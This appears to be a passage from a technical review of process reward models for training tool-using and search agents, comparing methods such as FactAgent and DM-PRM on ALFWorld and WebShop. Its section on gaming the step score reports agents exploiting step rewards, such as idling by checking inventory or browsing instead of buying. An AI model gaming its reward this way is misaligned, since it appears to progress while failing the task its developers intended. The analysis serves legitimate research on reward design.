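| Rule for combining step scores | Right answers chosen, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.25% |
| Average | 25.74% |
| Lowest step score | 23.68% |
| Product | 23.06% |

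The PRM would have been far behind the ORM with any of the other three rules for combining step scores. Nath and colleagues explain that the average and the minimum punish an early mistake even if the agent recovers. The highest score tends to fall on a late step, so this PRM may mostly be scoring how an attempt ends, much as an ORM does. The researchers did no reinforcement learning, but using the highest score as a training reward would also be risky, because an agent could earn a high reward with one good step and forty useless ones.

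The ToolComp paper also compared four kinds of step label, ranging from separate labels on each part of a step to a single label on the whole step, including the tool's output. The single label worked best. The paper chose the PRM version by accuracy on ToolComp itself but did not choose among ORM versions in the same way, so its comparison of the two somewhat favours the PRM.

### Estimating the usefulness of retrieved facts

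Search agents answer questions by looking things up, and the difficulty is deciding which searches helped. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) estimates this from outcomes, without a judge. Its agent, FactAgent, can search, record facts from the results, or answer. The training program groups recorded facts that mean the same thing. If a fact appears in $N$ of the attempts at a question and $S$ of those end with the right answer, its utility is

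$$\frac{S + 0.5}{N + 1} - \text{the share of all attempts that succeed.}$$

Here are three invented facts from a group of eight attempts, three of them successful:

| Fact | Attempts that recorded it | Successful ones | Estimate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0.70 | +0.33 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.38 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0.13 | −0.25 |

The agent earns a reward when it records a fact with positive utility, and a fifth of that reward goes to the search that found it. The utility estimates are noisy. For example, Fact B, which one successful attempt happened to record, scores higher than a fact that appeared in all three successes. When all eight attempts fail, the success rate is 0, so every fact has a positive utility, and rare facts have the highest. That may encourage exploration, but it also rewards irrelevant facts.

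The method uses potential-based shaping, which, according to the paper, leaves the best policy unchanged. But the program credits each action only with the immediate change in potential, as Setlur and colleagues do with their prover, so the 1999 guarantee doesn't fully apply.

The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference on seven question sets, for agents built on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

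| Agent | Training reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| FactAgent | Answers and facts | 51.2% |
| ReSearch | Answers | 48.0% |
| GiGPO | Answers, with step credit derived from them | 47.7% |
| Search-R1 | Answers | 43.2% |
| FactAgent without step rewards | Answers | 40.5% |

Removing the step rewards lowered FactAgent's score by 10.7 points, and by 14.4 on questions that require linking several facts. However, without them FactAgent did worse than Search-R1, which was also rewarded only for its answers. FactAgent has the extra task of recording facts, which it barely learns from an answer reward, so some of the 10.7 points probably come from fixing a difficulty that its own design created. FactAgent beat ReSearch by 3.2 points, although ReSearch had the advantage of searching Google instead of a local copy of Wikipedia. With a 3-billion-parameter model, FactAgent beat the best alternative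 by only 1.1 points.

*PRO-Step* (2026) instead trains a generative verifier to judge both the logic of a step and the evidence behind it, since an agent can reason correctly from an article about the wrong person. The verifier's scores guide a tree search that finds better and worse continuations, and the policy learns to prefer the better ones. *PRO-Step* presents this as filling a gap, because earlier work on PRMs has concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic alone can show whether a step is correct. Even VersaPRM, which covers several subjects, doesn't address how a step's reasoning depends on what the agent has retrieved.

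These search tasks aren't very long. FactAgent gets at most eight rounds per question, and the agents in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) get four turns.

### One yes-or-no question per action

Fan and colleagues tested longer tasks, with up to fifty actions. Their method, DM-PRM, gets its step scores from a decision model. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) defines this as a pretrained model that receives a situation, a question and a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer. In DM-PRM, the decision model receives a log of the agent's actions and their results, without the agent's reasoning. For each step, the question is whether it made progress toward completing the task. If $p$ is the probability of "yes", the step's advantage becomes

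$$A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{GRPO}} + w\,\frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\ 0.1)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all steps in the group, and $w$ is a weight. When every attempt fails, the first term says nothing about the task, but the second still separates picking up the right potato from walking in circles.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They added the step scores to GRPO and to two methods that already derive credit for each step from outcomes, GiGPO and GraphGPO. GiGPO compares attempts that pass through the same state, and GraphGPO builds a graph of the states that the attempts visited. The table shows success rates in percent.

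| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

The gains over GRPO are much larger than those from step rewards in most of the mathematics experiments, which supports the idea that step credit matters more in long tasks. But GiGPO achieves 20 of the 24 points gained in familiar rooms using outcomes alone. Adding the decision model to GiGPO or GraphGPO increases scores by only 2 to 7 points. For these smaller gains, Fan and colleagues report confidence intervals that exclude zero only on ALFWorld, and for GiGPO only in new rooms.

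GiGPO depends on several attempts reaching an identical state. This happens often in a small game but probably rarely on the open web or in a large codebase. A judge might therefore help more in those larger settings, but neither benchmark tests this.

The WebShop figures also have caveats. In the standard set-up, 91% of an environment's test goals can also appear in training. On test goals the agents had never trained on, DM-PRM raised GRPO from 69.2% to 77.0%, based on a single run of each. That is a gain of 7.8 points, compared with 13.1 in the standard set-up. The researchers ran the competing methods themselves, which makes the conditions more equal, but they changed one of GiGPO's default settings on WebShop.

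Scoring the 128 attempts in each round took about ten seconds, and scoring for a whole ALFWorld run cost under $20. The runs still finished sooner than those with plain GRPO, because an agent that completes its task stops early.

All these agents were small, with 1.5 billion parameters for DM-PRM, 3 and 7 billion for FactAgent, and 8 billion in ToolComp. A small untrained agent makes many obvious mistakes, and 38% of its steps in the first round on ALFWorld were invalid or had no effect. Step scores can remove such mistakes quickly. A stronger agent may gain less from them because it makes fewer obvious mistakes and its remaining errors are likely to be harder for a judge to spot.

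### Gaming the step score

Fan and colleagues also tried replacing the decision model with a simple rule that scored a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step, and 1 otherwise. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but didn't advance the task. After 60 rounds, its success rate in familiar rooms was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model. Each method was run only once.

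The paper concludes that the agent exploited the rule but not the decision model. On WebShop, however, the decision model's scores also misled the agent. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying averaged a score of 0.08 and searching 0.46. Comparing every step with the overall average of 0.20 therefore trained the agent to keep browsing instead of buying. In a pilot run, purchases per 128 attempts fell from 39 to 23 within three rounds. The researchers fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another. They also lowered the weight of the step scores to 0.3 and rewrote the question. The decision model needed no training, but people had to adapt its use to each task.

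There may be a milder effect on ALFWorld, where the decision model is instructed in its question to credit visits to new places. GRPO with DM-PRM solved more tasks in total than GiGPO, but in familiar rooms it solved only 53.4% within ten steps, compared with 62.9% for GiGPO. The scores seem to have made the agent explore more thoroughly but work more slowly.

As evidence against gaming, Fan and colleagues report that failed attempts almost never had a higher average step score than the median successful one. But the log given to the decision model includes whether the attempt succeeded, which makes this result less surprising. On ALFWorld, the outcome explained only 7% of the variation in scores, so the scores didn't simply repeat it. On WebShop, the question includes an instruction to use the outcome. Because these scores are given in hindsight, they don't provide the safety benefit of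 approving an action in advance.

The check also covers only the first 25 of 150 rounds, and gaming can appear late. When Cheng and colleagues trained on a mathematics PRM alone, accuracy collapsed at step 270. The ALFWorld agents still had a high success rate when training ended, so any gaming had done little harm by then. They also received an exact outcome reward throughout, because the game can detect whether the cup is in the cabinet.
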